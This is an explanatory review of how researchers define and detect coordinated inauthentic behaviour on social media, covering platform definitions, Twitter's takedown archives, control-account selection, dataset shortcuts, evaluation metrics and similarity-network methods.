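# Detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour on social media: methods, transfer between campaigns, and benchmarks

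## What coordinated inauthentic behaviour is

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the use of several social media accounts that act together while deceiving others about who they are, who runs them or whether they are connected. The best-known cases are influence operations, which are covert, organised efforts to sway public debate. A government agency or hired firm creates dozens or thousands of fake personas, which repost and praise one another while appearing unconnected. Facebook, Twitter (now X) and other platforms began to publish their findings about such groups after it emerged that Russia's Internet Research Agency had exploited Facebook to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers outside the companies have since tried to build detectors, mostly using accounts' public activity, but a detector that reliably finds one campaign often misses the next. Part of the difficulty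 is that the term combines coordination and inauthenticity, which need not occur together, and that Facebook, which coined the term, has reworded its definition several times.

### A platform's term

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, traces the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" to July 2018, when Facebook announced further action against the Internet Research Agency. That December Gleicher (2018), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, introduced a video explaining what the phrase meant and how it differed from "fake news". The definition, as quoted by EU DisinfoLab (2021), a research group on disinformation, covers pages or people who cooperate "to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing". It contains nothing about fake accounts, politics or governments. Facebook's rules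 on coordinated inauthentic behaviour were also close to its rules on spam, and in October 2018 it removed 559 pages and 251 accounts for breaking both.

A year later, Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, narrowed the definition. Fake accounts now had to be "central to the operation", and spam and fake engagement for profit moved to a separate category, "inauthentic behaviour", with penalties that could be as light as a warning. Gleicher's reason for judging behaviour rather than content was that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters had posted it. A detector will therefore not find these campaigns by checking facts.

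By the time of its *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), Facebook had added a requirement that the accounts be trying to "manipulate public debate for a strategic goal". The company, renamed Meta in 2021, later dropped that requirement. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for especially sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use "adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". The networks that the company removed under this label in 2018 and 2026 therefore met different definitions.

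Other platforms defined such behaviour differently. According to Mannocci and colleagues, TikTok took up Facebook's idea and in 2023 defined "covert influence operations" as coordinated, inauthentic behaviour by networks of accounts that mislead people and try to sway public discussion. Twitter, whose archives of removed accounts supply most of the labelled data in this field, used the term "information operations" and in 2018 limited it to manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. Platforms can judge the same campaign differently. Google and Twitter both classed Spamouflage, a propaganda effort against Hong Kong's democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit noticed the same low-quality, one-sided posts but did not consider them a violation of its rules. Romero Vicente (2024), of EU DisinfoLab, observed that platforms still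 choose their own definitions.

Most academic studies borrow Facebook's 2018 definition. Researchers who write their own tend to define whatever their method can measure. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) looks for "a surprising lack of independence" between accounts. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) defines coordination as a "latent, suspicious, or remarkable similarity between any number of users". Unlike Facebook's definition, neither requires deception. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, requires accounts to work towards a shared goal but not to have the same people behind them. Meta's policy assumes a network under common control, so a loose crowd of sympathisers could meet ISD's definition but not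 Meta's.

The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argued that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that deciding what counts as either is a value judgement. Nizzoli and colleagues measure how coordinated a group is on a continuous scale, but nobody has an equally good scale for authenticity.

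### Coordination without deception, and the reverse

Activists are the standard example of coordination without inauthenticity. Nizzoli and colleagues collected 11 million tweets from the month before the 2019 British election and compared the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most. Two of the small, tightly knit groups they found were campaigners against the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay, and campaigners for women whose state pension age had risen. Most of the loan charge group stayed connected when the researchers kept only the strongest tenth of the links in their network. These campaigners were open about their cause, but by similarity alone they stood out more than the supporters of either main party.

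A single fake account run by one person deceives its readers but is not coordinated with other accounts, so a method that looks for groups of similar accounts cannot detect it.

Fans who push a hashtag, like activists, are not engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The Intercept (2020) described how K-pop fans flooded #WhiteLivesMatter and similar hashtags with clips of Korean singers, making them unusable for their original purpose. Around the same time, teenagers on TikTok reserved seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and stayed away, which left the organisers with inflated expectations and a half-empty hall. The prank deceived the organisers, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users.

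Commercial spammers are harder to classify. They coordinate and often lie about who they are, but their aim is to make money. Facebook put them in a separate category in 2019, and Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. Meta's current wording no longer includes the aim of swaying public debate, so a sufficiently elaborate commercial network might now qualify as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Detectors do pick up commercial networks. When Pacheco and colleagues searched Twitter for groups trying to push up cryptocurrency prices, they also caught dense clusters of ordinary spam and advertising.

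A state's network of invented people is both coordinated and inauthentic, and it can be small. On 27 August 2026, Meta disclosed in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* that it had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts with links to people in Iran. According to *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, a summary by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, the operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and posted memes about American politics. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram personas.

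Harm is a third property, separate from coordination and inauthenticity. Some participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities from government surveillance while they organised online. Their activity was literally coordinated and inauthentic, but few people would want a platform to remove it. A hate group whose members post under their real names is harmful without being inauthentic.

### From judging accounts to judging groups

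Computer scientists were trying to detect deceptive accounts well before Facebook coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", and they assessed each account separately. They looked for social bots, which are accounts run by software that pass for people. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020), a survey of more than 230 detectors, dates the first such work to January 2010. The early systems computed features of each account, such as its followers and the timing of its posts, and a classifier trained on labelled examples used them to predict whether the account was a bot or a human.

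This worked while bots were crude. Bot makers responded with fuller profiles, then with stolen names and photographs, real friends, and a few malicious posts among many harmless ones. In an experiment that Cresci reports, hundreds of experienced social media users recognised older bots 91% and newer ones 24% of the time. Platforms removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. One classifier accurately detected the second generation of bots but failed on the third. Language models have continued the trend. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a simulation, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older datasets were less accurate against a botnet run by language models.

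From about 2012, several teams switched from examining accounts individually to examining many together. An operator who wants reach has to direct many accounts at the same target, which leaves evidence that no single profile contains. For example, Pacheco and colleagues note that one account changing its username is not suspicious, but a group of accounts rotating the same usernames among themselves is unlikely to be a coincidence. By 2018, new group-based detectors outnumbered new single-account ones for the first time.

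The second reason to switch was that many campaigns employ people, whom even a perfect bot detector would not flag. Pacheco and colleagues ran the accounts they had found through Botometer, a public tool that scores how automated an account looks, and in two of the three cases they could check, most of the coordinated accounts got human-like scores. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relation between how coordinated an account was and how automated it looked. Cresci notes that group methods can also fail, because a small, loosely coordinated set of bots may leave too little evidence and people who coordinate very closely can look like machines.

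### Why only one half shows in public

Mannocci and colleagues break coordination into actors, actions and intent. Outsiders can observe only the actions, for example by counting how often two accounts reposted the same posts or shared the same link within a minute of each other. Actors can lie about who they are, and they rarely say what they want. The platform holds the best evidence that two personas share an operator, such as log-in records and device details. In the Iranian case, readers saw what appeared to be students and designers posting memes, and Meta linked them to Iran.

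Researchers have used proxies for inauthenticity. Some treat a very high degree of coordination as proof of bad faith, which would wrongly label the loan charge campaigners as inauthentic. Others use bot scores, which miss fake personas run by paid staff.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) made a fairer attempt in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They compared ten Twitter campaigns with groups that coordinate legitimately, including members of the US Congress, British MPs and computer security academics, and trained a classifier on each group's daily networks of shared actions. The classifier recognised later activity from campaigns it had been trained on. It did clearly worse on new campaigns, mainly because it raised more false alarms about the legitimate groups. Nizzoli and colleagues cite this as evidence that such methods cannot separate authentic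 from inauthentic coordination, but Vargas and colleagues concluded only that the result was promising but not ready for use at scale. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, more cautiously describe "only limited results". In any case, the classifier was trained to recognise inauthentic campaigns using Twitter's own attributions, so it did not identify inauthenticity from the public data alone.

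### What a detector returns

A detector may return a ranking of accounts from most to least suspicious, a yes or no for each account, or a set of groups. Choosing a cut-off turns a ranking into yes-or-no answers. Cinelli and colleagues kept the 1% of links between accounts with the highest similarity and counted every account on such a link as coordinated. Groups carry more information because they show which accounts acted together. In tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria, Pacheco and colleagues found two clusters that a plain list of coordinated accounts would have merged, one amplifying messages in favour of the organisation and the other amplifying messages against it.

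To score any of these outputs, researchers need accounts whose status they think they know. Campaign accounts are those a platform has removed as part of an operation, and control accounts are those the researchers presume genuine. Suppose a test set of 1,000 accounts has 50 campaign accounts and 950 controls. The detector flags 40 of the campaign accounts and 20 controls, so it misses 10 campaign accounts. Suppose it also ranks all 1,000 accounts. The 60 flagged accounts come first, in the order 30 campaign accounts, 20 controls and 10 campaign accounts. Below the cut-off are 180 controls, then the 10 missed campaign accounts, then the other 750 controls.

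| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all accounts that get the right label | 970/1,000 = 0.97 |
| Precision | Share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Recall | Share of campaign accounts that the detector flags | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
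| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the F1 for campaign accounts and the F1 for controls | (0.73 + 0.98)/2 = 0.86 |
| AUC | Chance that a random campaign account ranks above a random control | 0.95 |
| Average precision | Precision at the rank of each campaign account, averaged over all of them | 0.76 |

Accuracy is nearly useless when only 50 of 1,000 accounts are coordinated, since a detector that flags nobody scores 0.95. F1 is harder to inflate this way because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two. Flagging all 1,000 accounts gives perfect recall, a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. Macro-F1 is higher than F1 because half of it measures how well the detector recognises controls, which is easy when nearly every account is one.

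The last two measures, AUC and average precision, use the whole ranking and need no cut-off. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of controls wrongly flagged at every cut-off from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. For average precision, a random ranking scores roughly the campaign's share of the sample, here 0.05. The last 10 campaign accounts, at ranks 241 to 250, lower AUC only slightly because just 200 of the 950 controls rank above them. They lower average precision more because precision at those ranks is at most 0.20. On a real platform, campaign accounts are much rarer than one in twenty, which lowers precision further.

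Precision can also mean different things in different studies. Pacheco and colleagues annotated accounts by hand and computed precision as the share of accounts in suspicious clusters that are coordinated. A loan charge campaigner counts as a correct detection by that standard, but as a false positive in a test against removed campaigns.

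## Collecting labelled accounts

Platforms identify campaign accounts using records that outsiders never see, and some platforms have published the accounts they removed. Researchers then collect control accounts themselves, from public data. Because the two groups are collected so differently, they will differ in ways unrelated to deception, and a classifier can score well by detecting only those differences.

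### Twitter's takedown archive

In October 2018 Twitter released more than 10 million tweets, the earliest from 2009, from the accounts it had linked to potential information operations since 2016. It tied 3,841 of these accounts to Russia's Internet Research Agency and thought the other 770 came from Iran. A collection of posts and profiles from removed accounts is called a takedown archive. By December 2021 Twitter had published 37 datasets from 17 countries, and more than 26,000 researchers had accessed them (Twitter, 2021).

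In June 2019 Twitter explained how it chose accounts for the archive. A team looked for coordinated manipulation using public and internal signals, and exchanged information with governments, law enforcement and other companies. It removed the accounts first, then investigated for several days to many months. Twitter published a group only if it found "clear, verifiable associations" with a state-affiliated actor, and only after checking for hijacked accounts and analytical errors. Outsiders cannot repeat this work because they lack the internal signals. *Twitter's Information Operations*, by Suiche, reports that Vijaya Gadde, who led legal and policy matters at Twitter, said the company connected accounts through phone numbers, email addresses and in some cases IP addresses.

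The campaigns in the archive have little in common except that they were removed. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives the sizes of 20 of them. A Chinese campaign from May 2020 had 23,750 accounts, which posted about 15 times each, while a Serbian one from February 2020 had 8,558 accounts, which posted about 4,700 times each. One of the Russian campaigns had 31 accounts.

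### What a label means

A label means that Twitter concluded an account belonged to a manipulative group that it could tie to a state. In 2019, for example, Twitter published 5,929 accounts, each of which it had judged to be part of a state-backed operation originating in Saudi Arabia. The label does not establish several other things a researcher might want to know.

The most important information missing from platform labels is which accounts directly coordinated, a gap noted by Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. The 5,929 accounts could have belonged to one team or thirty. If a method links two of them, nobody outside the company can check whether they worked together, so researchers can only score such methods account by account.

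A label also does not identify which of an account's posts belonged to the operation. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) point out in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* that the archive holds each account's whole timeline, including posts from before it joined a campaign. The timeline of a hijacked account may include years of its former owner's posts.

Attributions also change. Twitter later decided that 228 of the accounts in its first Russian release probably belonged to a Venezuelan operation. It also traced another 33 accounts, published in June 2019, to a commercial firm in Venezuela after first suspecting that they were the Internet Research Agency's. A study of Russian behaviour that used the first version of the data therefore probably included some Venezuelan accounts.

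According to X, the archive also leaves out deleted posts and accounts that never posted. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, the public version replaces user IDs and screen names with codes. X did this partly to protect genuine or hijacked accounts that it might have included by mistake, and it invites their owners to appeal.

The absence of a label is the least informative of all, because Twitter published only operations that it could tie to a state, while it was challenging up to 8 to 10 million accounts a week for platform manipulation of every kind. The archive therefore contains only campaigns that Twitter both noticed and could attribute, and a classifier trained on it learns what those campaigns looked like. In the same 2019 post, Twitter called it "equally flawed" to look for accounts that resemble those in the archive, because many bad actors imitate legitimate accounts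 and the search often catches real people with unpopular views. Twitter had its own reasons to discourage outside estimates of how many fake accounts it hosted, but the objection is serious.

### Choosing control accounts

The labels cover only campaign accounts. For comparison, researchers have to decide which genuine accounts a campaign account should resemble, and Seckin and colleagues review several earlier approaches.

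As comparison accounts, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) used both accounts picked by random ID number and accounts that followed at least five American politicians. Most people picked at random rarely discuss a campaign's topics, so a classifier can separate them from campaign accounts by detecting political content. Followers of American politicians are more similar to campaign accounts when the campaign is aimed at Americans, but they would make a poor comparison for a campaign about Hong Kong.

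Besides the legislators and security academics already mentioned, Vargas and colleagues used people who had posted a trending hashtag, and popular accounts found by a random walk through the follower network. Legislators are a demanding test because they really do coordinate, but they are unusual in most other respects, since they post under their own names and hold public office.

Users of the same hashtags are a better match because they at least took part in the same conversations. Cima and colleagues (2024) took the top hashtags from two campaigns and collected every tweet that used one of them in the campaigns' last four months. Guo and Vosoughi's *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter* covers 28 sets from 14 countries, but draws its background tweets from a 1% sample of Twitter. Sampling does little harm when studying topics,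 but it removes most of the evidence needed to study coordination. If two accounts repost the same tweet and each repost has a 1% chance of being in the sample, both appear one time in 10,000. Genuine accounts would therefore seem to have almost no reposts in common, while the campaign accounts kept their full timelines.

Seckin and colleagues identify another flaw in most hashtag-based controls. Researchers kept only the posts that matched the topic, so control accounts appeared to talk about nothing else. Seckin and colleagues wanted accounts that discussed the same topics at the same time as the campaign without belonging to it, along with their other posts. They treated each of 26 campaigns, which Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors, separately:

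1. They listed every hashtag that the campaign's accounts had used, and the dates of use.
2. They searched Twitter for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date. If a campaign account posted with #election on 10 September 2019, anyone else who used #election that day could become a control.
3. They downloaded up to 100 of each control account's posts from the matching dates, on any topic.
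4. They kept only the data fields that both groups had, and replaced account names, post IDs and links with codes. They coded both groups in the same way, so that a researcher can still see when a control account mentions a campaign account.

The dataset contains 303,000 control accounts, with more than 13 million posts, and about 15,400 campaign accounts. Three campaigns, attributed to the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Iran, supply over 60% of the campaign accounts. Nine of the 26 campaigns have fewer than 100 accounts, and one has five. The ratio of campaign accounts to controls also varies widely, from 240 to 370 in Egypt_UAE to 24 to 36,533 in Russia_4. Twitter's documentation would justify merging four groups of campaigns, such as Iran_2, Iran_3 and Iran_4, but Seckin and colleagues left that choice to users. The choice matters when training on one campaign and testing on another,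 because the two may not be fully separate.

The control accounts only partly match the campaign accounts. For the median campaign, control accounts used 31% of the campaign's hashtags, posted on 44% of the days when its accounts were active, and interacted with 17% of the accounts that the campaign mentioned, replied to or reposted. For Iran_3, they used 3% of the hashtags and interacted with 3% of the accounts.

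### A claim that did not survive a control group

Even imperfect controls can overturn a finding. Wang and colleagues, who had no control accounts, built networks of how often removed accounts from different countries engaged with one another, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states". *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question with the data from Seckin and colleagues.

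They looked at seven kinds of trace. Two were direct interactions, retweets and replies, between the accounts of two states. The other five were similarities in behaviour: retweeting the same posts, linking to the same sites, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and retweeting the same source within ten seconds of its post.

For retweets and replies, each account's suspicion score was the product of two fractions. If an account made 50 retweets, and five were of posts by the other state's accounts, which had written 1,000 original posts, its score is 5/50 × 5/1,000, or 0.0005. An account with the same five among 5,000 retweets scores a hundredth as much. The score is lower for very active accounts because they will occasionally retweet or reply to almost anyone.

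The raw totals suggested that accounts from the Egypt and UAE campaigns were connected to Qatar's, and Iran's to Cuba's. Pantè and colleagues then tested whether campaign accounts tended to score higher than the control accounts for the same two states. In 197 tests covering every pair and trace in the data, none of the differences was statistically significant. For Egypt and the UAE with Qatar, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. People who argue about Gulf politics retweet one another even without coordination.

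This finding leaves the claim about thirteen states without statistical support, but it does not prove that states never cooperate. The study covers only campaigns with controls, and Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that hashtags can select conversations much broader or narrower than the campaign's own.

### Shortcuts

Pantè and colleagues used controls to calibrate a claim. A classifier uses them differently: it searches for anything that separates the two groups, including what the collection process put there. A difference of that sort is a shortcut. In the datasets from Seckin and colleagues the largest is the length of the timelines. Campaign accounts have everything they posted, sometimes over many years. Control accounts have at most 100 posts from matching days. Dividing posts by accounts shows the size of the gap:

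| Campaign | Campaign accounts | Control accounts | Posts per campaign account | Posts per control account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela_2 | 33 | 3,865 | 17,256 | 41 |
| Cuba | 503 | 30,099 | 9,547 | 45 |
| Ecuador | 787 | 21,138 | 890 | 36 |
| UAE | 3,658 | 10,545 | 362 | 36 |
| Iran_4 | 2,519 | 7,612 | 101 | 40 |
| Thailand | 455 | 2,549 | 47 | 48 |
| Iran_5 | 104 | 1,247 | 24 | 34 |

In the Cuban data, an account with thousands of recorded posts is almost certainly a campaign account, whatever it posted. In the Thai data, campaign accounts have about as many recorded posts as other accounts, and in Iran_5 they have fewer. A classifier that learned from the Cuban data to associate more posts with campaign accounts would gain nothing from that association on the Thai data, and on Iran_5 it would be biased towards the wrong label.

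Silva and colleagues incidentally measured how well activity separates campaign accounts from controls. Before testing their own method on nine of the campaigns, they dropped accounts with too little evidence. An account needed at least ten posts with a retweet, a hashtag or a link, and at least ten different items of that kind that ten or more accounts had used. This is largely a filter for activity, and it kept 4,937 of 9,822 campaign accounts (50%) and 5,035 of 141,980 controls (3.5%).

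Flagging every account that the filter kept would give precision and recall of about 0.50, in data where only 6.5% of accounts belong to a campaign. On the UAE campaign alone, precision would be 0.86, recall 0.77 and F1 0.81. Silva and colleagues ranked only the accounts that the filter kept, so filtering does not inflate their scores, but it may inflate those of other studies.

Some detectors are designed to treat the gap in post counts as evidence. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026) models the timing of each account's posts and lists "an excessive number of posts compared with control users" among the behaviour that the model should pick up. Real operators may well post excessively, but when controls are capped at 100 posts, an ordinary enthusiast's full timeline would look excessive too.

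The hashtag search creates a less obvious shortcut. Every control account is in the data because it used one of the campaign's hashtags, whereas campaign accounts are there because Twitter removed them, and some may never have used a hashtag. An account without hashtags is therefore probably a campaign account. Popular, generic hashtags also tend to bring in more active users, although the 100-post cap hides how active they were.

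Some controls are themselves inauthentic accounts. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a campaign account that used #crypto. The search would then collect spammers who promote cryptocurrencies through networks of fake accounts, and the dataset would label them as controls. A detector that correctly flagged them would have lower measured precision.

### The earthquake rule

Research on bots shows how much of a field's reported accuracy can come from such shortcuts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) trained a decision tree on each of 11 widely used sets of Twitter accounts labelled as bot or human. Each tree was limited to four yes-or-no tests per account. Ten of the sets had a published best accuracy, usually from a far more complex model, and the small tree came within five percentage points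 of it on seven.

On one popular dataset, asking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave an accuracy of 0.98. The human accounts in it came from an earlier project that used Twitter to track natural disasters, so they had all tweeted about an earthquake. On another dataset, asking whether Twitter had verified the account was enough, because the collectors had started from well-known verified users and had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. On a third, much of the accuracy came from the account's creation date, probably because Twitter suspended spammers quickly and the spammers left to collect had new accounts.

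A simple rule might work on a dataset because bots really are easy to spot, rather than because the dataset is flawed. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a larger model on nine of ten datasets and testing it on the tenth, for each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans labelled correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of the datasets. It scored 0.77 to 0.84 on the other three, but those shared accounts with the training data or were collected in similar ways. If bots were easy to spot, a model trained on nine datasets should have worked on the tenth.

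Campaign data are not necessarily as bad as this. Seckin and colleagues matched topics and dates, which the bot datasets mostly did not. But a control group made up only of people who used a particular hashtag is similar to one made up only of people who tweeted "earthquake".

### Checks on a reported score

Anyone with the data can measure how much of a detector's score comes from shortcuts. The simplest check is to train a classifier on only three numbers for each account: its number of posts, the number of different days on which it posted, and the number of days between its first and last posts. This classifier should use the same training and test accounts as the detector. If it gets an F1 of 0.88 and the detector gets 0.90, using reposts, links and language has added 0.02. Hays and colleagues recommend training simple models alongside complex ones for this reason. A person can also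 read the rules of a shallow decision tree.

A second check is to trim each campaign account's history to the size of a control's, by keeping at most 100 posts from one day on which it used a search hashtag, and then run the detector again. The score will probably fall, partly because the detector can no longer use the shortcut and partly because trimming removes real evidence of coordination, such as two accounts reposting each other for three years. The original score is therefore optimistic and the trimmed score pessimistic.

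Matching accounts by activity is more thorough. Seckin and colleagues suggest selecting campaign and control accounts that were active over similar periods, and Tian and Rizoiu match controls to campaigns by topic and volume of activity. Matching works only if the control data contain busy accounts with long histories. A control with 100 posts cannot match a typical Cuban account, so matching within that dataset would discard most of the campaign's accounts and keep only the least active ones.

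The hashtag shortcut needs a separate test, using a classifier that sees only whether an account used any hashtags. If this classifier does better than chance, the detector should run without hashtags. It also helps to read the timelines of the control accounts that the detector ranks as most suspicious. If they turn out to be cryptocurrency spammers, the detector is better than its precision suggests.

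The number of accounts left after cleaning matters because two studies of the same campaign may not have tested on the same accounts. Seckin and colleagues' Ecuador set has 787 campaign accounts and 21,138 controls. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, reduced it to 620 campaign accounts and 12,858 controls. Silva and colleagues' filter left 227 campaign accounts and 358 controls. The base rate, or the campaign's share of all accounts, rises from under 4% in the original data to 39% in the last version. High precision is much easier to achieve at a higher base rate, so detectors' precision can't be compared across the three versions.

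### What researchers can no longer collect

Better data would remedy these flaws, but collecting it for Twitter is now close to impossible. The company ended public releases in December 2021, citing technical problems and risks to its employees' physical safety, and switched to sharing data with a group of approved researchers called the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. In August 2022 it stopped naming the actor behind a campaign and gave only a presumed country of origin. Later data therefore do not show whether two campaigns from one country had the same operator.

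The consortium had little time to work before Elon Musk bought Twitter. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, recalls an analysis of six networks that had targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. Twitter removed the accounts the day before the purchase, and the analysis came out within days. It found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets had received no likes. Euronews (2023) reported that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium had left since the takeover.

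In 2021 Twitter promised to keep its existing datasets available "indefinitely", but Pote and colleagues write that the company no longer offers them. Copies survive elsewhere. Seckin and colleagues publish the posts themselves, with identities replaced by codes, but many older control datasets contain only post IDs, which a researcher has to send back to Twitter to retrieve the text.

That retrieval depended on Twitter's API, which let programs request data from the platform. Bastos describes the several versions that Twitter once ran for developers and academics, and looks to the European Union's Digital Services Act for a possible replacement. Free academic access ended after the takeover. Nearly every researcher Dang interviewed for Reuters said they could not afford the new prices, and most respondents to a survey said they had cancelled or paused studies because of the changes. Tim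 Weninger, an engineering professor at Notre Dame, described trying to track operations linked to China without the API as "flying blind". The new prices also prevent anyone from building longer control timelines for the old campaigns.

X has also removed a very useful field from its data, the name of the app that sent each post. Pote and colleagues used this field to study 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. One app was named "Tweetbot for iOS" but with a Greek capital omicron in place of the O, so that it looked like a legitimate program. Several of the Internet Research Agency's accounts posted through custom tools with names like "masss post4" and "masss post5". In another cluster linked to the agency, five apps ran just 12 accounts between them, and the activity of four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. They only retweeted, mixing real news outlets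 with accounts that posed as local newspapers, and a reader of any one account would have had little reason to notice the coordination.

The app field also explains some coordination that no account holder intended. Pote and colleagues signed up a test account for one of a family of browser games that 33 of the campaign accounts had used. The game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying its owner. Two strangers who played the game could therefore follow the same accounts, and a researcher could not tell why without the app's name.

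When Pote and colleagues added app use to an unsupervised detector, which learns without labelled examples, its median AUC across the 26 labelled campaigns rose from 0.56 to 0.64. The datasets from Seckin and colleagues still include app use, but they contain no posts after 2020.

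## Measuring how alike accounts behave

Detectors that look for groups usually begin by scoring how alike each pair of accounts behaves. The scores are based on coordination signals, which are kinds of shared action such as reposting the same posts or linking to the same pages. They form a similarity network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose links show how similar each pair is. Two accounts can have a strong link without ever following or mentioning each other, so the network can connect accounts that are presented as unrelated.

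### The signals

According to the survey by Mannocci and colleagues, most studies use a single signal, and the most common is reposting the same posts. Every signal also flags some people who are doing nothing wrong, and an operator can avoid any given signal.

| Signal | What it can catch | Who else it flags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reposts | Accounts that amplify the same authors | Supporters of one party or cause | Accounts that write their own posts |
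| Same links | Promotion of a website | Regular readers of one news site | Campaigns that post few links |
| Same hashtags | Attempts to make a topic trend | Everyone discussing the same event | Campaigns that vary their hashtags |
| Near-identical text | Posts copied from one script | People quoting a headline, prayer or slogan | Reworded versions of the script |
| Same images | Memes and photographs from one stock | People passing on a popular meme | Heavily edited pictures |
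| Reposts within seconds | Software that amplifies chosen accounts | Harmless automated feeds | Software with a built-in delay, and most human operators |
| Same posting times | Accounts on one schedule or in one office | People in one time zone or watching one match | Teams that stagger their accounts |
| Same posting app | Accounts run with one tool | Ordinary users of an uncommon app | Operators who use the official app |

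*Online Coordination* (2022), by Ng and Carley, distinguishes simple actions from complex ones that need extra processing. A post's ID is enough to tell whether two accounts reposted the same post, but to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the researcher has to choose a measure of similarity and a cut-off. For images, Pacheco and colleagues reduced each picture to a histogram of its colours, which changes little when somebody resizes the file.

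Researchers can also make a signal stricter. Most hashtag studies treat a single shared hashtag as a match, but Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same order, which is much less likely to happen by chance. The stricter rule will miss a team whose members choose their own hashtags.

### From shared items to a score

The standard procedure comes from Pacheco and colleagues, whose 2020 preprint appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. It works for any signal that can be written as a list of items:

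1. Link each account to the items it used, such as the posts it reposted. For posting times, the items are half-hour slots.
2. Give each item a weight that is higher if few accounts used it.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of accounts from their weighted items.
4. Remove the weak links and examine the groups that remain.

The weighting is called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It comes from text search, where a word that occurs in nearly every document says little about any of them. In one common version, if account *u* used item *i* a total of *c* times, and *n* of the *N* accounts used that item at all, the weight is

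$$w_{u,i} = c_{u,i} \times \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_i}\right)$$

The similarity of two accounts *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i w_{u,i}\, w_{v,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_{u,i}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i w_{v,i}^2}}$$

It is 0 for accounts with no items in common and 1 for accounts that used the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 accounts share a popular link, including A, B and C, who each share it once. A and B also share a rare link that only four accounts shared, while C shares a different link that four accounts shared. The popular link gets a weight of ln(1 + 1,000/500) = 1.10, and each rare link gets ln(1 + 1,000/4) = 5.53.

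| Account | Popular link | First rare link | Second rare link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 5.53 | 0 |
| B | 1.10 | 5.53 | 0 |
| C | 1.10 | 0 | 5.53 |

A and B have identical rows, so their similarity is 1.00. A and C have only the popular link in common, so their similarity is 1.10² / (1.10² + 5.53²), or about 0.04. Without weighting, every link would count as 1, and A and C would score 0.50 for sharing a link that half of all accounts shared.

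Weighting does not help with accounts that have done very little. If A and C had each shared only the popular link, their similarity would be 1.00 whatever the link's weight, because the weight cancels out of the formula. Cosine similarity also ignores volume, so two accounts with the same two links score as high as two accounts with the same 200. Studies therefore drop accounts with few items before computing similarity. Many studies count shared actions instead of using the cosine, but two very busy accounts will share many actions by chance. Neither score accounts for how much similarity chance would produce, which has to be calculated separately.

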